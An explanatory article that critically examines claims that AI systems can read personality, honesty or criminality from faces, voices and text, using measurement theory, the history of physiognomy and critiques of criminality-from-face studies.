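# Evaluating claims that AI models can infer hidden human traits

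## What is being claimed when a model is said to read a hidden trait?

In trait inference, a machine learning model estimates something about a person that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty, extraversion, sexual orientation or criminal intent, from what a camera, microphone or keyboard can record. Since the 2010s, researchers and companies have announced models that they say can do this from photographs of faces, voices, video and text. Police forces, airports and employers use some of them. Critics see much of this work as a return of physiognomy, the doctrine that bodily appearance, especially the face, reveals character. Defenders answer that neural networks can combine many weak signals that a human judge would miss.

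Faception, a start-up in Tel Aviv, made one of the bluntest claims. According to The Washington Post's *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016), the company had built 15 classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories, and said its technology could identify extroverts, geniuses, great poker players, white-collar criminals, paedophiles and terrorists. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, put the accuracy at 80 percent for certain traits and gave this reason why the method should work: "Our personality is determined by our DNA and reflected in our face." The company's website promised to reveal personality from a facial image alone, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Machine learning hucksters invent an AI racist uncle that predicts your personality* (2018).

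That combines three claims: that faces carry information about these traits, that Faception's software extracts it, and that genes explain the link. The software could score 80 percent on some collection of photographs even if genes did not explain the link. It could do so even if faces carried no information about these traits, provided the photographs of terrorists differed from the others in lighting or source. The Post's report does not describe the people the company tested or explain how it knew which of them were geniuses.

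In one reported trial, before a poker tournament with 50 amateurs, Faception compared their photographs with a database of professional players and named the four amateurs it expected to do best. Two of the four were among the three finalists. Random picks would do at least that well about once in 70 tournaments, so the result is some evidence that Faception's picks were better than chance. But it is only one tournament, and the start-up that organised it shared investors with Faception. If the professionals in the database were mostly men in a particular age range, and the more experienced amateurs were too, age and sex alone could have produced good picks.

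Companies still make such claims. In TechRound's *Meet Ali Khosravi, Chief Executive at AI Personality Company Facevue.ai*, Khosravi says that Facevue's software can estimate the standard "Big Five" personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a single selfie, about as accurately as a friend would. In November 2026 the New York start-up millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that works from interviews, emails and calls. The company says the model covers 50 traits and has 90% predictive accuracy, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026).

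### Traits, states, intentions and acts

"Terrorist" could mean someone who has committed an attack, someone who is planning one, or someone with the temperament for it. Much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up such meanings. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (Goldenfein, 2019) lists what developers now try to classify from images: what type of person someone is, what they are doing, what they are feeling and how they will probably act.

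A trait is a lasting disposition, such as extraversion or a quick temper. A state, such as anger or stress, comes and goes within minutes. Physiognomists were concerned with traits. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) quotes Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's 1778 definition of physiognomy, which excludes "all temporary signs of emotions". An intention is a plan, which a person may drop. A lie is an act in which a person, at a particular moment, states something they believe to be false.

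Each kind of claim therefore needs different evidence. A trait score should stay much the same when the same person is tested a month later, whereas a stress score that never changed would be useless. Testing a claim about intention requires waiting to see what people do, and even then someone who planned a theft but decided against it will look like someone who never planned one. Claims about acts have a more basic problem, which Practical Ethics' *Hide your face?* (2016) raised against Faception. Committing a crime doesn't change a person's face, so a classifier that uses the shape of the face could at most detect a disposition to offend, not the offence itself.

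Some products cover all four. VibraImage, a Russian system that police and security firms use in several countries, analyses video of tiny head movements. *Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020) lists outputs including neuroticism and extroversion (traits), stress and tension (states) and "suspiciousness", which operators use to pick out people who might be about to do harm. In South Korea, police and university researchers have worked on using the same head movements to detect lies. The inventor, Viktor Minkin, told The Conversation (*AI is being used to profile people from their head vibrations*) that the system is not AI and is based on "transparent equations", though it may use AI processing where technically necessary.

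Government plans also blur different claims. In its 2027 budget request, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, asked for $30.3 million over five years for a new kind of polygraph. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency wants it for both vetting staff and "insider threat detection". Detecting whether an employee has lied is a different task from predicting whether they will leak documents. Declassified slides had described tools that estimate a third trait, trustworthiness, from text, voices and faces. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked about these tools, the agency replied that its current polygraph research involves no micro-expression or vocal analysis. The agency did not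 address the models that scan language for deceptive patterns. It is hard even to establish what Thorsten-4 is supposed to infer, because millionways announced at the launch that the model predicts intent but wrote on its research page that it does not infer intent.

A developer of software that guesses age from photographs can compare its guesses with recorded dates of birth for thousands of photographs and publish the average error. No comparable record exists for extraversion or dishonesty, so researchers use a stand-in, such as a questionnaire score, a criminal conviction, or an observer's opinion that a face looks angry. How well the stand-in represents the trait is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. Researchers can check only part of a claim that someone lied, because a record can often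 show that a statement was false but not that the speaker knew it.

### How developers build and test a classifier

Suppose a company wants a classifier for extraversion. It collects photographs of a few thousand people as inputs. Each photograph needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give, so the company has everyone fill in a personality questionnaire and labels the high scorers' photographs "extravert".

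The next step is to train the model, usually a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable weights to turn the pixels of a photograph into a single number. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program compares each output with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Sublime stresses that this process uses no expert knowledge of the subject. The program keeps whatever correlations reduce the error, so if the extraverts in the collection smile more or own better cameras, the weights will come to reflect smiling or camera quality.

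A large network can memorise its training photographs, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on new people. The company therefore sets some people aside before training, runs the finished model on their photographs and compares the outputs with their labels. Nearly every accuracy figure in this field comes from a held-out test like this. The test measures the model's accuracy on new people from the same collection. Applying the figure to job applicants or airline passengers assumes that they resemble the people in the collection in the ways that matter.

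*AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a study of business graduates, shows how soon that assumption is needed. The researchers used a network trained on photographs of people who had also completed Big Five questionnaires. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they then ran it on the LinkedIn photographs of more than 96,000 MBA graduates from top US programmes. For these graduates they had career records instead of questionnaires, so they could show that the scores predicted school rank, pay and job moves. Those predictions do not by themselves establish that the extraversion score measured extraversion in these people.

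### What the numbers mean

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which the software flags a person. Here is an invented test on ten people, four of whom have the trait, with the threshold at 50.

| Person | Has the trait | Score | Flagged at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 92 | yes |
| B | yes | 81 | yes |
| C | no | 70 | yes |
| D | yes | 64 | yes |
| E | no | 48 | no |
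| F | yes | 45 | no |
| G | no | 41 | no |
| H | no | 27 | no |
| I | no | 18 | no |
| J | no | 9 | no |

Accuracy is the share of all ten people whom the classifier labels correctly. It gets C and F wrong, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom it flags, which is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag, which is 5 out of 6, or about 83%.

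The threshold is a choice, and moving it trades one kind of error for the other without changing the model. At a threshold of 40, the classifier flags all four people who have the trait, so sensitivity rises to 100%. It also flags C, E and G, who do not have it, so specificity drops to 50% and accuracy to 70%.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Pairing each person with the trait with each person without it gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs in the table. A and B outscore all six people without the trait, D outscores five and F outscores four, so the person with the trait scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs. The AUC is therefore 87.5%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping.

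Accuracy alone can make a model look much better than it is. In this example, a program that cleared everybody without looking at the photographs would be 60% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero. Faception's 80% accuracy figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Accuracy counts mistakes among everyone tested, but Popular Science's *Start-up is selling AI that claims to identify terrorists* took the figure to mean that one in five people the system labels a terrorist would be innocent. The share of mistakes among the people flagged is a different number (one in four in the table), and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the trait is in the population. Because terrorists are so rare, a system that looks for them would have a far higher share than one in five.

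### Physiognomy before computers

The idea that a face shows character is much older than any of these products. An article from McGill University traces it to ancient Mesopotamia and dates its mass appeal to the late 1700s, when the Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater published heavily illustrated books on the subject. Charles Darwin nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* because the captain, a keen physiognomist, thought a man with a nose like Darwin's would lack determination. A 1902 handbook still taught that a drooping nose is evidence of deceit.

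In the 1870s Francis Galton ran a fair statistical test of whether criminals share a distinctive look. He exposed portraits of several criminals on a single photographic plate, expecting individual quirks to blur and shared features to stand out. Goldenfein recounts that the supposed criminal look instead faded in the composites, and that Galton found a "common humanity" in them.

Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician of the same period, drew the opposite conclusion from weaker evidence. During an autopsy of Giuseppe Villella, an alleged criminal from the south of Italy, Lombroso noticed a hollow at the back of the skull that seemed to resemble the skulls of apes. He developed a theory of the "born criminal", a throwback to an earlier stage of evolution who could be recognised by bodily marks. The theory lost its standing partly because Lombroso had no valid control groups. Finding that many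 prisoners have large jaws shows nothing about crime unless they are compared with people outside prison from the same regions and the same poverty. Otherwise, the comparison will pick up differences in region and poverty. By the time the theory lost its standing, it had done a good deal of harm. Sublime notes that racists used physiognomy and Lombroso's theory, along with the reading of bumps on the skull, to justify slavery and later eugenics.

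### Why agreement is not accuracy

Physiognomy survived its failures in part because it feels right. Alexander Todorov, a psychologist then at Princeton, has spent much of his career studying why. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* summarises research showing that people form an impression of a stranger's character after seeing the face for less than a tenth of a second, and then act on it. They are more likely to vote for politicians who look competent, and they give harsher sentences to people who look untrustworthy. Psychologists have also built mathematical models that can make a face look more or less trustworthy, which is possible only because people largely agree on what trustworthy looks like. Even three-year-olds judge faces consistently, according to a 2014 study cited in Dolan (2026), *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to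 predict criminality*.

Judges can agree in their impressions of a person in a photograph and still be wrong. A hundred people can all call a man shifty because they share a stereotype about narrow eyes, even though he has never cheated anyone. To measure accuracy, we have to compare their impressions with what the man is actually like. If the judges disagree, we know only that some of them are wrong.

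When researchers have checked impressions against facts, accuracy has been poor. In one early study, people guessed men's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs and were right about 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 52% with photographs that the men's friends had posted. For guesses about wealth, it fell from about 57% with dating-site photographs to 51.5% with pictures taken under standard conditions. Most of the small success seems to have come from how people chose to present themselves rather than from their faces.

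Opinions about a person are much easier to collect than facts, so the labels used to train and test a model may only record strangers' impressions. One branch of computer vision is accurately called "apparent personality analysis". If the labels are impressions, a model can score well on a held-out test by predicting what strangers will think, and the score will contain no information about the person photographed. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Dolan describes experiments in which popular language models judged competence and likely criminality from arbitrary facial features, much as people do. These models learned from text and pictures that people produced, so a chatbot's agreement with a human first impression is not independent evidence that the impression is correct.

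A customer's agreement with a result doesn't show that the result is correct. Facevue's chief executive cites as encouraging that users recognise themselves in the results, and that their friends recognise them even more quickly. Disagreement can also be explained away. When Wright tried VibraImage in Tokyo, it returned an aggression score of 52.4, just above the normal range of 20 to 50. A director of the company that makes it said that Wright was potentially a very aggressive person and probably did not know it. The subject cannot contradict the score if any objection can be put down to a lack of self-knowledge. Comparison with an outside measure can contradict it. A study from Kagawa University in Japan compared VibraImage's assessments with existing psychological tests and found almost no correlation.

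## What must be shown before a score counts as a measure of a trait?

The Kagawa researchers had to compare VibraImage with other psychological tests because no record shows how aggressive a person really is. Psychologists had met this problem with their own questionnaires by the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what developers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the reasoning behind the committee's main new idea, construct validity. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The question of construct validity arises whenever no available record or outcome adequately defines the quality being measured.

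Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step.) The 0.50 needs no interpretation if the developer claims only that X is related to sweating. But if the developer claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students could also sweat at the news. So Cronbach and Meehl added more imaginary findings. X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which would be odd if X measured ambition.

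These findings bear on anxiety only because psychologists have a theory of how anxious people behave. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. People who accept different networks cannot validate a test for one another. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assaults and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility will support the test for the second psychologist but count against it for the first.

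The network must also make predictions that can fail, and the VibraImage director's explanation of Wright's score made none. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation." A developer whose prediction fails may revise the test or the theory, but must then collect new data. Cronbach and Meehl argued that nobody should use the test to measure the trait in practice until the predictions hold up.

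### Reliability and the limit it sets

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this theory to machine learning, where they think developers too often confuse a construct with whatever they measured in its place. They begin with reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. In one of their examples, a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly ever changes that much in a year. A face classifier would be similarly unreliable if a person's extraversion score jumped between two selfies taken the same afternoon.

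A highly reliable score can still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models that grade text, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Averaging many measurements tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would still give the wrong height difference between them.

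Low reliability, on the other hand, puts a ceiling on how well a score can agree with anything else. The standard model treats each observed score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = correlation between the true values × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

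The correlation between the true values cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation can be at most the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a selfie classifier 0.5. Their scores can correlate at most √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same trait.

This helps in interpreting published results. If a company reports a correlation of 0.75 for that classifier, then either the sample was small and the result was lucky, the reliability figures are wrong, or the two measures share errors, perhaps because information about the test answers leaked into the model. If the company reports 0.30, comparing it with 0.63 suggests a correlation of about 0.47 between the true values. The higher figure is little help to an employer, who has to work with the actual scores, and those correlate only 0.30 with the questionnaire.

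### Kinds of validity, and what would count against a claim

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing outside it. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways a measure can fall short. It can leave out important parts of the construct. A measure of extraversion based on a single photograph surely does this, since a photograph cannot show how often someone seeks company. A measure can also include something outside the construct. A history test, for example, also measures reading ability if its questions are so wordy that poor readers fail it. A claim to measure extraversion is therefore doubtful if the score leaves out most of what psychologists mean by the word, or if it changes with the lighting in the photograph.

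Convergent validity is a score's agreement with other, validated measures of the same trait. A correlation near zero, like VibraImage's in the Kagawa study, counts against the claim. A high correlation is good evidence only if the other measure doesn't share the score's faults. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It treats a new arrest as a new offence. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, but this agreement would provide no information about false arrests or crimes that never led to an arrest.

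A score should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it is distinct from measures of other things. An "extraversion" score that correlates with age or attractiveness as strongly as with extraversion lacks it. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to quantify the problem. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, the square of that correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common. At least 16% of the reliable variation in the "creativity" scores therefore has nothing to do with creativity.

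Criterion validity is the relation between a score and an outcome that the user cares about, such as job performance. Researchers can record the outcome at about the same time as the score (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). A score that predicts the outcome no better than chance counts against the claim. The MBA graduates' face-based scores did predict pay, but a score that measured attractiveness or family wealth instead might do so too.

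Incremental validity is the improvement a score brings over information the user already has. If an employer can predict performance just as well from age, education and work history alone, the face score adds no incremental validity. Jacobs and Wallach quote a dilemma for new measures, which people distrust if they disagree with the established measure and don't need if they agree with it exactly. A quicker measure can sometimes avoid this problem. A selfie takes less time than a questionnaire, so software that closely reproduced the questionnaire's scores would be worth having even though it added nothing to them.

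Messick objected to letting developers choose among these. In his view all of them are evidence for a single judgement about what the scores mean and whether they justify what people do with them.

### Two traits measured by two methods

Convergent and discriminant evidence are most informative together. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In this invented example, software scores extraversion and conscientiousness from selfies, and friends rate the same people on both traits. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

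| | Software: extraversion | Software: conscientiousness | Friends: extraversion | Friends: conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: extraversion | (0.80) | | | |
| Software: conscientiousness | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Friends: extraversion | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Friends: conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | (0.75) |

The 0.25 correlation between the software's extraversion score and the friends' extraversion ratings doesn't show that the software measures extraversion, although a company could publish it and, with a few thousand people, it would be far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The software's extraversion score correlates almost as well (0.22) with the friends' ratings of a different trait, conscientiousness. The software's two scores also correlate 0.65 with each other, far more than either correlates with the friends' ratings of the same trait. The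 most likely explanation is that both scores mostly reflect something about the selfies, perhaps smiling or picture quality, that also makes a slightly good impression on friends. Unreliability can't explain the low correlations with friends' ratings, because these measures are reliable enough to correlate as high as √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77.

Campbell and Fiske asked that measurements of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero. This correlation should also be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The software meets the first requirement, barely meets the second, and fails the third. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, which can only be checked with at least three traits.

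Real data can look worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reprinted results from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of courtesy, so the children hardly distinguished the two. But peer ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with honesty scores on the word test. Those scores had a reliability of only 0.38, against 0.80 for the peer ratings, but these reliabilities still allowed a correlation of up to 0.55.

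Campbell and Fiske found better results in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists who had lived and worked in small teams for six days. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but 0.48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. Campbell and Fiske considered this study typical of the best personality ratings of the time. So even human judges who know each other have trouble passing the test that a selfie classifier would have to pass.

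### Why predicting a label well does not validate the label

Machine learning developers usually offer a different kind of evidence, the held-out test, which checks a model against labelled data. *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), argues that this tests only one very narrow kind of validity. It adds that many researchers using a set of labels doesn't mean that anyone has validated it.

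Suppose a questionnaire sorts 70% of people correctly into extraverts and others, and a classifier matches the questionnaire for 90% of new people. If the classifier differs from the questionnaire only where the questionnaire is wrong, it is right about 80% of people. If it differs only where the questionnaire is right, it is right about 60%. The published accuracy is 90% in both cases, because the held-out test only compares the classifier with the questionnaire. Developers also seldom know how often the questionnaire itself is right. Many labels come from popular psychological measures, and Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many of these measures is unknown.

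When a label is a poor measure of a trait, predicting the label more accurately can do more harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe programs that US health systems use to pick the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. Many of these programs predict future costs instead of needs, and patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients who can get treatment. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such program, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. More accurate cost predictions would have reproduced that gap more closely. The same problem arises when convictions stand in for criminality, or annotators' opinions for emotions.

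Cronbach and Meehl noted that calling one measure the "criterion" gives it an authority it may not deserve. In their example, a psychologist checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an otherwise easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than the test is. If the test and the ratings agree, they have something in common, but we still have to find out what it is.

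A model can become a better measure of a trait than the labels it was trained on. Cronbach and Meehl give the similar example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now trust over that sense. Physicists had reasons for the change that did not depend on how hot or cold things felt. Different observers read the same temperature, samples of a substance melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. A company that says its software measures a trait more accurately than its training labels needs evidence of this kind, which a held-out test cannot provide.

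### Spelling out the whole argument

With so many kinds of evidence available, a developer will be tempted to collect whatever is easiest. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, saw this as a serious risk and proposed that the developer first write down every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision. Kane calls this the interpretive argument. The developer then looks for evidence on its weakest parts. Kane warned that research without such a plan can move quickly without a clear direction.

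Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because software gave the applicant's selfie a low extraversion score. The argument for that decision needs all of these to be true:

- Another selfie of the applicant would get a similar score.
- The score agrees with the questionnaire that supplied the labels.
- The questionnaire measures extraversion.
- The agreement holds for people applying for this job, as well as for the volunteers in the training collection.
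- Extraverts do this job better.

The usual held-out test provides evidence for the second of these, but only among people like the volunteers. A company can raise its accuracy from 85% to 95% without adding any evidence for the other four. Kane later stressed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of scores, never the test itself, so a selfie score might be acceptable for suggesting seating plans but indefensible for hiring.

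Kane's method assumes that the developer can define the construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that approaches of this kind give little help with that step, and recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's network. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, the step comes near the start. Before building anything, the developer narrows a loose idea to an explicit definition that specifies the concept's observable signs. In their experience, machine learning researchers often skip this and go straight from the loose idea to the measuring instrument. A developer who goes from the word "criminal" to a folder of photographs has skipped it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of AI models' own abilities, calling many AI benchmarks largely useless or misleading because they lack evidence of construct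 validity.

### When is prediction enough?

A developer may reply that none of this matters if the tool is useful, and Cronbach and Meehl partly agreed. An employer with no interest in blocks may still ask applicants to manipulate them because the scores predict something the employer does care about. Messick similarly conceded that the wordiness of the history test helps prediction if the job requires both reading and historical knowledge.

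A call centre may want to know which applicants will leave within six months. Payroll records show who left, so the label is the outcome itself. If a voice model predicts departures among later applicants to the same call centre better than the application form does, the manager can use it without knowing whether it responds to patience, boredom or a regional accent that goes with a long commute. Prediction is enough here, provided that the developer claims only that the score predicts leaving and doesn't call it "conscientiousness".

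If the company opens another office across the country, the predictions of a model that relied on accent may be worthless there, and the manager could not have known this from the earlier results. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about counsellors, who often have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured its correlation with the score. Counsellors therefore need to know what a score measures to judge where it will work.

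Many buyers of trait-reading software are in the counsellor's position. A border officer rarely finds out whether a traveller lied, so the officer cannot check the software's predictions and has to rely on tests done elsewhere. Applying those results at the border assumes that the software responds to lying itself rather than to something peculiar to the original test. That assumption is a claim about a construct, even if the seller mentions only accuracy.

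Even if the prediction is sound, that doesn't settle how the call centre may use it. Messick distinguished harm caused by an invalid measure from harm that follows from a valid one. If the model gives people lower scores because of their accent and the manager reads a low score as low conscientiousness, the score misdescribes them. If the manager correctly reads the score as a forecast of who will leave, validity studies still can't settle whether an employer should turn people away on that basis, because that is a policy question.

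## Did face classifiers learn to recognise criminals?

In November 2016, two engineering researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted a paper describing classifiers that separated photographs of criminals from photographs of other people (Wu and Zhang, 2016). They later reissued it with a reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They chose criminals because they expected an easy case. They reasoned that if faces reveal character at all, it should show in people with such abnormal traits, so a low score would refute physiognomy. That is reasonable, but a high score supports physiognomy only if nothing else about the photographs differs between the groups.

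The study used 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. To represent non-criminals, it used 1,126 photographs that a program had gathered from websites. These men's jobs ranged from waiter and truck driver to lawyer and professor, and about half had university degrees. The other 730 photographs represented criminals. Chinese police authorities had published 330 of them in notices about wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the rest in confidence.

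Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier and tested them by cross-validation. They split the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The best classifier, a neural network designed for images, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUC of 95.4%. A program that labelled everyone a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

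Hashemi and Hall (2020) reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing criminals from non-criminals by their faces in the *Journal of Big Data*. They used 5,000 front-view mugshots from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) database for the criminals, and 5,000 faces from five other collections for the non-criminals. They retracted the article the same year. Their *Retraction Note* cites their failure to seek ethics committee approval and mentions no fault in the method.

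In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a program by two professors and a graduate student. The press release said the program could predict whether someone is a criminal from a picture of their face, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" (Machine Learning Times, *An Algorithm That 'Predicts' Criminality Based on a Face Sparks a Furor*, 2020). It also said a paper would appear in a Springer Nature book. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) reports that the university removed the release at the request of the faculty involved. On 23 June, more than 1,000 researchers and other academics published a letter condemning the paper, and Springer Nature confirmed that it would not publish the paper (Genetic Literacy Project, *Race science?*, 2020). A Springer statement quoted by Optalitix, a company blog, dates the rejection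 to 16 June, a week before the letter.

Without the paper, outsiders cannot check which photographs the Harrisburg team used or what "no racial bias" meant. If it meant that the program made equally many errors for each race, the program could still be biased. When police arrest innocent people of one race more often, a program that reproduces the arrest records perfectly also labels those people as criminals, but none of these labels count as errors when checked against the records.

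### What else differed between the photographs

Bowyer and colleagues imagine a collection in which all the criminals wear black hats and everyone else wears a white one. A network could score 100% on it from the hats alone and be useless for finding criminals. In Hashemi and Hall's collection they found several differences that matched the labels just as completely:

- All the criminal photographs came from NIST, and all the others came from elsewhere.
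- The criminal photographs were scans of printed pictures, made with one model of camera. The others showed live people and came from various cameras.
- The criminal images were PNG files, a format that keeps every pixel intact. The others were JPGs, which lose some detail in compression.
- The criminal images had been grey from the start, whereas Hashemi and Hall converted the others from colour.

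Some of these differences are invisible to people, but software can detect them. Forensic analysts identify cameras by the faint pattern of noise that a sensor leaves in its pictures, and some now use neural networks to do it. The network's 97% accuracy may therefore show only that it could detect the Kodak camera that digitised the mugshots. Hashemi and Hall wrote that the difference in sources "might have slightly contributed" to the result, but they had not measured how much it contributed.

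Bowyer and colleagues could not explain why the study had 5,000 front-view mugshots when NIST lists only 3,248 images of 1,573 people in the database. If the 5,000 included several pictures of the same person, some people may have appeared in both the training and the test photographs. The network could then have raised its score by recognising individuals.

Bowyer and colleagues ran an experiment to show how easy it is to separate two collections of pictures. They took 1,721 front-view faces from the NIST mugshots, which they labelled criminal, and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which they labelled non-criminal. They reduced each picture to numbers describing the direction of the edges between light and dark in each small patch. Then they trained a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a deep neural network, on 60% of the pictures. It classified 95.86% of the remaining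 pictures correctly.

Next they ran a cross-dataset test, which meant trying the same classifier on pictures that other people had collected in another setting. They used 689 faces from FERET, a face-recognition dataset in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The classifier labelled 63% of the faces criminal, when a working detector would have labelled almost none that way. Perhaps this happened because FERET's posed portraits look more like mugshots than like everyday snapshots.

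The experiment shows that a classifier can score in the high nineties on photographs from such different sources even if faces carry no information about crime, so the 97% result is very weak evidence that they do. It doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network relied on the same cues, because Bowyer and colleagues built their own classifier and did not test the original.

### Wu and Zhang's checks

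The photographs in Wu and Zhang's study were more alike. All were ID-style portraits, and the researchers removed the colour, evened out the brightness and smoothed away traces of compression. But all the criminals' photographs came from the police, while the non-criminals' came from the web. Wu and Zhang said in their reply that, to the best of their knowledge, the criminals' pictures were ordinary government ID portraits. Organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the others for their websites.

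Some critics noticed that men in the published examples of non-criminals wore white-collared shirts. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face before training, which removed the collars. But cropping did not remove the difference in social status that the collars suggested. Wu and Zhang apologised for not controlling for status, which they could not do because they had no data on it. They speculated that accuracy would drop if they could.

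Wu and Zhang also complained that critics had ignored their random-label test. Some critics suspected overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of a small training set that do not hold for other people. So Wu and Zhang labelled the photographs at random and repeated the whole procedure. They argued that if the procedure could turn accidental details into a high score, it should do so with random labels too. Average accuracy was 48%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the 89.5% accuracy was not a fluke of a small sample, and that the two sets of photographs differ.

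But the test cannot show whether they differ in the men's faces or in how the photographs were taken. In the example of the black and white hats, random labels mark about half the black hats "criminal" and half "non-criminal", so hat colour no longer predicts the label and accuracy falls to 50%. With the real labels, it returns to 100%. Wu and Zhang's random labels likewise broke the link between the label and the source of the photograph, along with any link between the label and crime. We should therefore expect accuracy near 50% whichever link the classifiers had been using.

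Wu and Zhang could have run a more informative check by testing whether a classifier could also distinguish between the two sources of their criminal photographs, the wanted notices and the police department's files. If it could, that would have suggested it was sensitive to the source of a photograph.

The researchers tested whether traces of particular cameras explained the result. They added random noise to the pictures to mask these traces, and the network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9% at the highest noise level. The drop is hard to interpret because noise obscures faces too. A better test used only the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which depend much less on the camera's sensor. Three simpler classifiers still reached between 79% and 84% accuracy with these positions, so camera traces cannot be the whole explanation.

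Finally, they took four casual photographs each of ten male students and found that the classifiers' verdicts were consistent more than 83% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many students the classifiers labelled criminal, because a classifier that labelled every casual photograph criminal would be perfectly consistent.

### Were the non-criminals smiling?

Wu and Zhang identified three facial measurements that differed between the criminals and the non-criminals. The criminals' upper lips were about a fifth more curved, the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was about a fifth smaller, and the inner corners of their eyes were slightly closer together. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a 2017 course, points out that smiling spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip. Men who smile less would therefore have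 a more curved upper lip and a smaller angle between nose and mouth, as the criminals did.

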